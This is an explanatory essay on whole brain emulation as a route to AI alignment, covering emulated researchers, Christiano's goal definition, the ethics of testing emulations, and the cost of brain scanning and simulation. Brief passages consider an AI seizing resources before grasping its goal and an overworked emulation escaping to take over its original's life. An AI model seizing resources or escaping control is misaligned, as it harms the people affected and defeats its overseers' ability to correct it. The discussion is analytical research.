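Dalrymple proposes emulating people and running them faster so that alignment research can keep up with AI. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher, except that the researcher would be a copy of a human. Twenty researchers, each copied ten times and run at three times human speed, could do 600 years of work in one year. The actual benefit would be smaller, because ten copies of one person will tend to miss the same mistakes.

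Emulations could also supervise other AI systems, answering questions faster or more often than a living person could. For both jobs, an emulation only has to stay reliable until the work is done. It doesn't need to be superintelligent or to settle what is good.

One sceptic argued in 2026 that even this is too much to expect. Common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think, so an imperfect emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane. Even a perfect one would face conditions that nobody has experienced. For example, if it ran 10,000 times faster than everyone else, an hour's wait for a reply would feel like almost 14 months. The sceptic adds that researchers can examine language models more closely than human minds, and will have put far more work into testing them.

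Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, says one reason to trust emulations more is that people know roughly how human minds work and what it looks like when something is seriously wrong with one. That knowledge would help people recognize depression or paranoia in an emulation, but a software error might also produce a state that no living brain could be in.

Knowing somebody well doesn't show how they would use enormous power, either. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. Another replied that people would think very hard about safeguards once uploading looked practical. They probably would, but the safeguards would have to restrain someone who could copy themselves and think faster than their guards. The sceptic also objects that emulations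 would probably arrive after powerful AI and cost much more to run, so they might matter only if governments had paused AI development.

### Making an emulation smarter

Enhancing an emulation into a superintelligence is riskier, because the changes that make it smarter might also alter what it wants. Taylor accepts that enhancement could cause some drift but thinks the gain in ability could easily be worth it. The 2026 sceptic replies that if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, making them vastly more intelligent could alter it far more. The effects might also be harder to understand than those of changing an AI whose structure people had designed.

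Gradual enhancement would let unmodified copies check each step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each upgrade has a 2 percent chance of damaging something the person cares about. After 50 upgrades, there is a 36 percent chance that nothing has been damaged. If the unmodified copies catch and reverse nine out of ten harmful upgrades, that chance rises to 90 percent. This assumes that the copies can still judge a mind that has become more capable than theirs. They would also have to tell damage from improvement. Someone who becomes wiser may stop wanting revenge, and a copy that still wants it could mistake the change for damage.

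Enhancement also brings back the problem of ontological crises, because a much smarter emulation will discover things that don't fit its human concepts. Unlike an AI such as the diamond maximiser, it would already reinterpret its values as a person does, which is the ability de Blanc proposed studying. This advantage seems a stronger argument for emulation than the claim that no translation is needed, since a mind that keeps learning will always need some.

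Emulations may also struggle to compete with purpose-built AI. Wyeth expects human brains to be less efficient, by more than a constant factor. He thinks emulations could safely write software tools that they fully understand, but doubts that this would let them keep up. Without a pause in more dangerous AI research, they would have to learn to improve themselves quickly while keeping their values, which he considers very hard.

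### Using an emulation to define a goal

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a way to use an emulation without building one first. The AI's goal would be a mathematical definition that refers to what an emulated person would eventually conclude. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers record detailed data about one person's brain.
2. They define H, a model of that person, as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains the data. Nobody has to carry out the search.
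3. They define an imaginary environment in which H has unlimited computing power and as much time as it needs to think about what is good.
4. They define U as the number that H finally gives as its answer.
5. They build an AI that acts so as to make U as high as possible.

The number can depend on the AI's actions because H has enough computing power to simulate the AI and worlds like ours. If H concludes that curing a disease is good, it can return a high number when it sees the AI cure the disease. H could also use the number to encourage the AI to replace itself with a better design.

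*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. The definition is exact, although nobody could count that far. We can still tell that *n* is less than half of 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, because no even number above 2 is prime. Similarly, the AI might never calculate U but could still work out that torturing people would lower it.

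The proposal avoids some of the obstacles to specifying values directly. The AI doesn't have to find "person" or "happiness" in its own world model to identify its goal, because the brain data and the definition pick out one individual's judgement. H also doesn't need a utility function at the start, since it can spend centuries deciding what to aim for. But the proposal depends on strong assumptions about the search, the person and the AI.

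The search for the best explanation of the brain data has to find a model of the person. It could find something else, much as Yudkowsky's agent with the webcam might explain its observations with a program that simulates an alien civilisation. The explanation would then fit the data, but something other than the person would choose the goal.

The person also has to stay sane and keep their values. In the discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader compared the setup to kidnapping someone and making them spend their life on a single moral question, which they might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could use the unlimited computing power to create pleasant surroundings and a community of other emulations. Critics thought the person might equally well create endless entertainment and never finish. Small early choices could also affect everything that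 followed. Christiano noted that a person who realised they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

Finally, the AI has to understand what the definition is about. A critic imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data, and adding an instruction to recover the data by brute force. U would be the same, and we could still guess that torture lowers it, because we know the hash came from a human brain. An AI that looked only at the formula could not work this out. It would have to recognise where the formula came from, and perhaps watch or question the people who wrote it. Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as we are could do this, but he had doubts.

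An AI that was slow to understand its goal could do a lot of damage in the meantime. More computing power would help it estimate U, so it might take over the resources people need before learning that H would object. One participant answered that an AI clever enough to take over for H's sake could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. This is reasonable if the AI realizes both things at the same time, but seizing resources is useful for almost any goal, so the AI might see the use of taking over before it sees that it should avoid destruction.

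Christiano did not consider his proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

### Would one person's copy tell us what people value?

Researchers could make more modest use of a working emulation by studying it. The 2026 sceptic thinks they can learn most of the same things more easily in other ways. They can interview and survey living people or invite them to take part in experiments, and language models have already learned a lot about human values from text. Neuroscientists may also discover how the brain forms values long before anyone completes an emulation.

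An emulation would still allow experiments that surveys don't. Researchers could run a copy of Nadia with a deadline for her will, then run it again from the same starting point without one. They could also change the order of the questions between runs to see whether her answers changed, since the second run would have no memory of the first. This would reveal much more about her behavior and brain activity, but someone would still have to decide which signals were wants and which were biases. Christiano avoids this by letting the emulated person decide, but then the answer depends on how that person reflects.

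The outcome also depends on who is emulated. Two volunteers could reach different conclusions about religion or the treatment of animals even after centuries of thought. Christiano's emulated person could consult a community, but would first have to decide whom to include. Wyeth doesn't see this dependence on the individual as a flaw, because he rejects the idea of shared "human values" and aims only to align one AI with one person. That would do little to protect anyone else if the AI became powerful enough to decide everybody's future. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* doubted that even one person's values always settle into a single stable form.

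Researchers could emulate many people and let them negotiate. This would represent more views, but someone would still have to choose the volunteers and set the rules. Surveys and language models seem better for learning what people value today. Emulation has a clearer advantage for finding out what particular people would think after reflecting for much longer than a lifetime.

### Could partial success make AI more dangerous?

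Researchers would learn to emulate parts of the brain long before the whole. One critic argues that this makes emulation research harmful by default. A finished emulation might help people control AI, but AI developers could use a good model of how neurons learn without copying anything that makes people kind. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 percent of brain emulation would be worse than not starting.

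Machine learning could make this worse. Suppose researchers can't discover how some brain cells change over time, and instead train a substitute until the whole system performs well. The result would be more capable than the unfinished emulation, but not much more human. It might act like Alice for half a minute and then gradually diverge from her as the substitute had more influence on its behavior.

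Supporters could keep the work secret, or copy brains without trying to understand them. The critic doubts that a project this large could avoid leaks, and argues that pure copying would be impractical because researchers need to build and test partial models along the way. The critic concedes that mapping the brain's wiring may be safer than studying how it learns.

The 2026 sceptic is much less worried and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, which supports the low estimate. The critic replies that neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much that AI developers could use. The danger therefore grows as a project approaches success, so past experience is a poor guide to an ambitious programme.

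### What would people owe an emulation?

If an emulation has experiences and interests like a person's, its makers can't treat it as mere software. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, explore this through a fictional emulation called Emma. A company called OpenMind creates her by combining the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years in confused, dreamlike states before she can think coherently. The company then tests and adjusts her until she is safe and useful.

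Many of the usual safety measures become disturbing when applied to someone like Emma:

| What OpenMind does | How it helps with safety | Why it may wrong Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe she has escaped | Shows how she acts when she thinks she is free | Deceives her about her whole situation |
| Erases memories and alters her goals | Stops her from planning against people | Amounts to brainwashing |
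| Deletes versions that fail | Keeps dangerous copies from spreading | May kill many distinct people |

Bradley and Saad describe ten such wrongs, which also include causing her to suffer, confining her and making her work without pay or free consent. They think there is a strong moral presumption against creating and aligning such beings until people have dealt with these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

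A faithful copy of one willing volunteer would avoid some of this. It wouldn't begin as a mixture of other people's minds, and if its values were already good, nobody would need to change them. But its makers would have to check whether it was faithful, which could require confining, monitoring and perhaps deceiving it. A failed copy might be a damaged person. The volunteer could agree to all this, but probably couldn't consent on behalf of a copy that later changed its mind.

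Christiano's proposal might harm the emulated person less if the AI only reasoned about them. If it simulated them in detail to improve its estimate of U, it could put them through centuries of experience. Running emulations of trusted researchers would risk such harm more directly, since the work depends on keeping many copies busy. Wyeth suspects that an emulation forced to work constantly without reward might try to escape and take over its original's life, so mistreating a copy could also make it less safe.

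## What would it take to scan a human brain?

Copying a particular person would require a map of that person's brain, because wiring differs between individuals, even between genetically identical worms. The map, called a connectome, would have to cover about 86 billion neurons and the synapses between them, where one neuron releases chemicals that act on the next.

In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Emulation was then largely theoretical, and the only complete connectome was that of a worm with about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then and divides the work into recording a living brain's activity, mapping a brain's structure after death, and building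 a working model from both.

### Preserving and cutting the tissue

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after death. In laboratory animals, researchers prevent this by pumping fixatives, chemicals that hold the brain's structure in place, through the brain as the animal dies. They then remove the brain, stain it and cut it up. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so it is much harder to get the chemicals to every part of it evenly. The largest human sample mapped so far was a fragment that surgeons had removed during an operation for epilepsy, so it doesn't show that a whole human brain can be preserved this way.

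Electron microscopes need extremely thin slices, often about 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. Laid side by side, slices of a whole human brain would cover 40,000 square metres, or more than five football pitches. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that doubts emulations would be safer than AI, estimates that a human brain would yield 30 to 40 million slices of about 10 square centimetres each. Researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain cut it into more than 25,000 slices, according to Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. A human brain has about 1.2 million times that volume, so it would yield about 30 billion slices of that size.

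### What electrons and light can show

Axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, can be as thin as about 50 nanometres, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. To trace the fibres and find the synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart.

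An electron microscope uses a beam of electrons instead of light and can show far smaller details. Researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium to make the cell membranes stand out. Some microscopes pass the beam through slices of tissue. Others scan the surface of a block, and then a knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer to expose the next surface.

The images show the shapes of cells very well but little of their chemistry. A synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, the proteins that pick up the chemical signal. Different receptors look alike under an electron microscope, as do different ion channels, which affect how readily a neuron fires. Researchers can tag particular proteins, but only one or two in each slice. Shape does offer some clues. Software has used electron microscope images to infer the main signalling chemical of most neurons in FlyWire, an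 online map of a fly's brain. But knowing which chemical a neuron releases doesn't reveal how many receptors the receiving neuron has for it.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope's resolution. Researchers soak fixed tissue in gel-forming chemicals, attach its proteins to the gel, loosen the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water, which makes the gel swell equally in all directions. If the tissue becomes 16 times as wide, a 250-nanometre blur in the image covers only about 16 nanometres of the original brain. In *Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used this approach to trace neurons and synapses in mouse cortex, distinguishing details about 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 nanometres apart in depth. However, this much expansion multiplies the tissue's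 volume by about 4,100, so a human brain would become nearly 5,000 litres of gel.

The great advantage of this method is that researchers can add fluorescent antibodies that stick to chosen proteins. Tavakoli and colleagues could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones in the same sample they used for tracing. Others have stained more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by repeating the process. But antibodies reveal only the proteins researchers choose to look for. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, has warned that modeling a neuron accurately might require hundreds of different molecular labels.

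### How long would the imaging take?

An international group using X-rays has reached an imaging speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. The voxels in its images are 300 nanometres wide, too large to show synapses. Reducing their width to 10 nanometres would multiply their number by 27,000.

The best electron microscopes use 91 beams and can image an average of 100 to 200 million voxels a second, including stoppages. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ 10-nanometre voxels. At the higher speed, one microscope would take 79 years to scan it, so 20 would take about four. Zanichelli and colleagues give this only as a projection, although the memo describes it as something that has happened.

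The expansion microscopy estimates start from a block of 0.001 cubic millimetres, which Tavakoli and colleagues imaged in six and a half hours. Another group has built a light microscope that records voxels 56 times as fast, but its resolution is far too low for this job. The last row of the table applies only if somebody can combine that speed with the resolution Tavakoli and colleagues achieved. A microscope-year is one microscope running day and night for a year.

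| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy at its best sustained speed | 79 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with the faster optics | 7 | 16,000 |

These figures agree with the memo's, but the 16,000 is much less certain than the 190,000 because nobody has demonstrated the combination. The 16,000 also covers only one pass through the tissue, and five rounds of staining and imaging could raise it to 80,000. The electron microscopy figure may also be too low. Based on a current mouse project, Zanichelli and colleagues expect a whole mouse brain to need 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, which is at least two and a half times the figure in the table.

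Estimates of the cost vary even more. The memo puts a human scan by electron microscopy at around $100 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain, or $480–720 billion when scaled up to a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and even at the lowest rate, the total would be $1.7 trillion. Mass production would presumably reduce that, but Schons's own guess of tens of billions of dollars for a first human emulation seems to depend on a cheaper method. Expansion microscopy is faster, and 16,000 microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each would cost $3–4 billion and finish the scan in a year. Staff, chemicals, buildings and computers would be extra.

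Images of a whole human brain would also take up 2.4 zettabytes at two bytes per voxel, or about 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression that has worked on electron microscope images could cut this by a factor of 128, to about 19 exabytes, which is within reach of the largest data centres.

The finished map would be roughly a millionth the size of the uncompressed images. The memo allows 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, or about 2 petabytes in total. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so identifying the two that a synapse joins takes 74, leaving 26 for the synapse's position, type and strength. Recording the amounts of 20 proteins at each synapse, at 8 bits per protein, would bring the total to about 5.5 petabytes. The number of synapses is uncertain. One estimate gives 164 trillion for the neocortex, the brain's outer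 layer, alone, and estimates for the whole brain run up to 1,000 trillion. Even with that many synapses, the map would be easy to store, so the hard part is extracting it from the images.

### Tracing the neurons

Researchers first line up the images so that each fibre continues from one to the next. In a recent fly project, they used a generative AI model to fill the narrow gaps between blocks of tissue, Michal Januszewski of Google Research said in an interview reported in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. This makes tracing easier, but the filled-in parts are plausible guesses about tissue that nobody imaged.

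Software then identifies which voxels belong to each cell. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons, and people have to find and correct these errors. Even rare errors matter, because a fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images. If the software had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the fibre at each image, it would follow the whole length less than 1 percent of the time. With a 1 in a million chance, it would succeed 95 percent of the time.

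In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or the full-time work of 150 million people for a year. The true figure could be higher, because many neurons in a small sample are cut off at its edges, and correcting just the nearby branches of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. It could also be lower, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and many of those are small and simple.

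Automation is improving quickly. Januszewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that a new AI system let people proofread 84 times as fast when the images were high-quality. At that speed, proofreading a human brain would still take about 1.8 million working years, which is impractical without further gains, but a mouse brain would take only about 1,500. The Wellcome Trust had earlier estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, far more than imaging it.

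E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, hopes to avoid most of this work with barcodes. Viruses deliver genes that make each neuron produce a combination of marker proteins that serves as its barcode, so software can recognise two separated pieces of the same cell. E11 Bio, which is developing the method, forecasts that it will make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper. Its demonstration used 18 proteins, which allow about 262,000 combinations. In a human brain, some 330,000 neurons would share each combination, so software would also have to use their positions to tell them apart. The viruses must also reach the neurons while the brain is alive, so a human volunteer would have to accept the treatment before death. A promising virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

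### What have researchers mapped so far?

| Animal | Neurons | Largest connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

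The worm's connectome, published in 1986, took about 15 years. Computers were then too weak to help much, so researchers traced neurons by hand on printed images and combined the results from several worms. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, followed in October 2024. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The male fly map took about four years.

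The maps of the mammal samples are far from finished. Software has found 523 million synapses in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, but by January 2025 people had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 of its roughly 120,000 neurons. In the human sample they had fully corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

No complete mouse connectome existed when the memo appeared in 2026. American research teams are working on pieces of up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain, and the Allen Institute in Seattle leads one of the efforts to scale up to a whole mouse brain. A change in government funding priorities in 2025 seems to have affected another effort, led by Harvard, though its technical work appeared to be continuing. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

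### Why a scan can't be repeated

Scanners that work on living people are far too coarse to map synapses. The best have a resolution of about 100 micrometres, and in the human sample a cube of that width contains about 16 cells and 150,000 synapses. Microscopes that can show individual living cells reach only about a millimetre into the brain. Mapping the synapses therefore requires killing the tissue and cutting it up.

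Fixation also ends all neural activity, so researchers have to record any data they want on how the neurons behave before fixing the tissue. For the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, they recorded almost 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced the tissue, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*. In people, electrodes can record at most a few hundred neurons at once.

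The memo warns that researchers might discover only after scanning a human brain that they had missed an important molecule or used too low a resolution in some region. It says such a mistake could not be undone, which is slightly too strong. Researchers can stain and image slices again if the method keeps them on tape or silicon wafers, and they can apply further rounds of antibodies to expanded tissue. But microscopes that shave away the surface of a block of tissue destroy each layer, and no later stain can restore a torn slice or a molecule that washed out during preparation.

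Mapping whole mouse brains first would expose many of these mistakes, and the memo recommends mapping at least one and probably several. Researchers could build a model from each map and compare its behavior with how the mouse had behaved. That would test the method on a mouse's habits and memories, but it could not show whether the same measurements would capture what a particular person cares about.

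## Would a complete scan be enough to reproduce the person?

A map of every synapse in Alice's brain would show which neurons can signal to which, but not how each neuron responds to the signals it receives or how its connections change as she learns. An emulation needs all of this information and must stay accurate for as long as anyone plans to rely on it.

Matching someone's behaviour for a while is much easier than emulating them. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

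### What the wiring leaves out

In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron, each incoming signal raises the neuron's voltage, some of the voltage leaks away before the next signal, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. A wiring diagram doesn't record how quickly the voltage leaks, so two neurons with identical wiring can behave differently. Suppose both receive a steady series of 6-millivolt signals and fire at 15 millivolts above their resting level. The first loses a fifth of its voltage between signals, so it climbs to 6, 10.8 and 14.6 millivolts and fires on the fourth signal. The second loses half, so it levels off at 12 millivolts and never fires.

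More detailed models track the ion channels that let current through the cell's membrane, or divide the neuron into several connected compartments. They reproduce real neurons better but can take a hundred times as much computing. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Simulating every atom is infeasible, because such simulations usually cover a few microseconds at most, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

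Synapses also change with use, and the slower changes are less well understood:

| Timescale | What changes | How well models capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | The neuron's voltage | Researchers have tested the basic equations for decades |
| Up to a few seconds | A synapse's response to repeated signals | Simple models fit experiments well |
| Minutes to hours | The lasting strength of a synapse | Rules fit particular laboratory experiments, but may not hold for natural activity |
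| Days to weeks | Which synapses exist | Most simulations leave this out |

In a standard model of changes over seconds, each synapse has a store of resources that runs down with use and then refills. If the store starts at 100 and each signal uses half of what is left, three signals with no time to refill between them will have strengths of 50, 25 and 12.5. A common rule for lasting changes strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Simple versions fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates.

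Hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, affect how neurons respond and how synapses change. Even the worm *C. elegans* has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and researchers have identified 461 matching peptide-receptor pairs. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them. In the mouse brain, researchers have identified between 500 and 850 peptides but have sensors for only a few.

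### Why the slow changes are hardest to learn

A scan requires dead tissue, so it shows each synapse at only one moment and doesn't reveal the rules by which synapses change. To learn those rules, researchers would want to see the same synapse before and after an experience, in a working brain.

Researchers can partly do this with neurons grown in dishes. They stimulate the neurons, preserve some after an hour and others after a day, and compare them. But this compares different neurons, rather than the same ones over time, and a dish may not reproduce what happens in a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical 2026 memo, estimates that a million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. These estimates were made with help from an AI model, and the memo describes them as rough. Nobody knows how many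 measurements would be needed.

Researchers could also work out the rules by simulating a synapse's chemistry. One recent simulation took about 2,400 hours on one processor core to model ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal. The simulation covered only one chain of chemical reactions, and learning involves many, acting over minutes or hours.

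Researchers might need to do most of this work only once. The memo suggests that people differ mainly in their wiring, so rules learned from some brains would largely apply to others. But genes also affect the rules, so an emulation of Alice would need to account for hers.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of its roughly 300 neurons. A 2023 experiment by Francesco Randi and colleagues suggests one reason. They used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some signals travel outside the synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model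 that combines data from many worms may not describe any of them.

As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of a whole worm was BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The researchers checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the properties of the rest from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of model neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in real worms. The typical error in these correlations was about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the researchers fitted the model to much of the activity it reproduces. The model also cannot learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

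Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds. Their results imply that predicting about two minutes of activity, a small fraction of a worm's roughly two-week life, would take some 30 times as much data, or recordings from more than 8,000 worms.

### What have fly and mouse models matched?

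The fly's wiring has been more useful. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to build a leaky integrate-and-fire model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used predictions of each neuron's chemical signals to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons would activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

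The model then predicted which neurons would respond in feeding and grooming, and what would happen if experimenters silenced or activated them. It was right in 91 percent of 164 comparisons with experiments. The feeding results are a less independent test, because the researchers had used part of the feeding circuit, but not the grooming circuit, to set the synapse strength. Researchers can therefore learn a great deal from wiring about how a brain responds to a stimulus. However, this model has no body, and its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them. Because every synapse has the same strength, the model could hold a memory only in the pattern and number of its synapses.

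Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) reproduced a fly's movements without copying its brain. They trained an artificial neural network to control a detailed virtual fly, which walked and flew much like real flies. Lifelike movement alone is therefore weak evidence of emulation.

Existing models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The model matched the neurons' average firing rates and their preferences for moving patterns. A later study found that the electrical currents in the model did not match recordings, and improved the model by changing the strengths of connections. So a model can match how often neurons fire without matching the currents that make them fire.

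Wang and colleagues (2025) used 900 minutes of recordings to train a neural network to predict how mouse neurons would respond to videos. It did well on new videos, and what it learned from some mice helped it predict neural responses in others. Like the worm predictor, it learned from activity instead of wiring, so its success shows that activity can be predicted, but not that a scan would be enough to predict it.

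Different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce almost the same activity, so it is hard to know whether any of these models works for the right reasons. Having both the activity and the wiring of the same animal would help. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours and are now mapping its brain. They could then test a model built from the map against those recordings.

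But two hours of activity would reveal little about slow learning. Most brain simulations so far keep the long-term strengths of synapses fixed. The memo expects such an emulation to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, because it could not form new memories. It would be useless as a researcher or as someone meant to decide humanity's future.

### Recognisable but changed

An emulation that does learn could learn in slightly the wrong way. According to the memo, the brain's moment-to-moment workings are fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning seems more delicate. Some common sedatives make it harder to form memories, antidepressants can alter how people process emotions, and lack of sleep disrupts how people store what they learned that day. An emulation of Alice with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore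 talk sensibly and seem like her at first, then gradually change in mood and personality, like someone who had taken a drug for years.

This comparison is partly reassuring. Many people take antidepressants or sleep badly for years, and most still love their children. But a drug acts on a brain whose other controls still work, while errors in an emulation might affect those controls too. Being able to think and speak is also a low standard for preserving someone's values, since people with pain asymbolia can do both.

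Small errors could also build up. Suppose the connections behind Alice's attachment to her friends faded 0.1 percent a day faster than they should. After a week they would be only 0.7 percent too weak, and nobody would notice. After a year they would be 31 percent too weak, and after ten years 97 percent. Seeing her friends would renew some of these connections, so the loss might be much smaller. It might be larger if caring less about her friends led her to see them less.

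### How could anyone tell?

Researchers could question Alice thoroughly before the scan and ask the emulation the same questions afterwards. But it might remember her answers and repeat them, so they would also need to ask new questions. Her friends could judge whether it reacted to unfamiliar situations as she would have. This could be good evidence that the scan had captured her values as they were.

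A complete scan would not show whether the emulation would keep Alice's values. The scan would have killed Alice, so there would be no original to compare with the emulation ten years later. People's values also change, so a change in the emulation's values wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong. To tell, researchers would have to know how Alice's own values would have changed.

A partial test would be to run several copies, each with a different set of learning rules that fits the laboratory data, and give them the same experiences. If every copy still cared about Alice's children after ten years, the remaining uncertainty about the rules would matter less, although all the copies could share the same mistake. If the copies disagreed, at least one would be wrong.

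Tests on animals would be less ambitious but easier to check. Genetically identical flies differ in habits such as whether they tend to turn left or right, and each fly keeps its habit for days. If a model built from one fly's brain predicted that fly's habit better than models built from other flies, the scan would have captured something specific to that fly. Researchers could also teach a mouse to fear a sound before scanning its brain, then check whether the fear lasted about as long in the emulation as in living littermates. That would test slow learning directly, though only for a simple fear.

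The field has no agreed test of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues call for tests that go beyond predicting neural activity, including behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference. They rated existing models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them. One of their scales for what a model can do runs from learning over seconds to learning over years, and another runs from no personality to a complete one. An emulation trusted with lasting power would need to be at the top of both.

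### What would it cost to run one?

The memo starts from a model that divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second:

- 86 billion neurons at 3.45 million operations a second each come to about 3 × 10¹⁷.
- 170 trillion synapses at 80,000 operations a second each come to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

The synapses account for 98 percent of the computation. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 H100s. Moving the data in and out of memory on every update would need millions.

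Nearly all those updates are unnecessary, because very little happens at a synapse until a signal arrives. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a program that updates each synapse only when a signal arrives needs about 100 operations a second per synapse instead of 80,000. This lowers the total to about 3 × 10¹⁷. Practical overheads could raise it to 10¹⁸, but arithmetic is no longer the main limit.

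The chips still have to hold the current state of every synapse. At 32 bytes each, which includes what the synapse needs for learning, 170 trillion synapses take up 5.4 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs about $2 an hour to rent. The memo also considers deleting the weakest synapses to save space:

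| Synapses | Memory needed | H100 chips | Cost per hour | The memo's rounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 | 40,000 chips, $80,000 |
| Delete some of the weakest | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 | 20,000 chips, $40,000 |
| Delete most of them | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 | 10,000 chips, $20,000 |

The memo's rounding therefore makes emulation look slightly cheaper than its assumptions imply. If the numbers that record learning have to stay precise, the memory needed rises to 4.5 petabytes and the cost to about $112,000 an hour. The cheaper estimates also assume that synapses can be deleted without changing the person, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Deleting a weak synapse could remove part of a memory or the beginning of a new interest.

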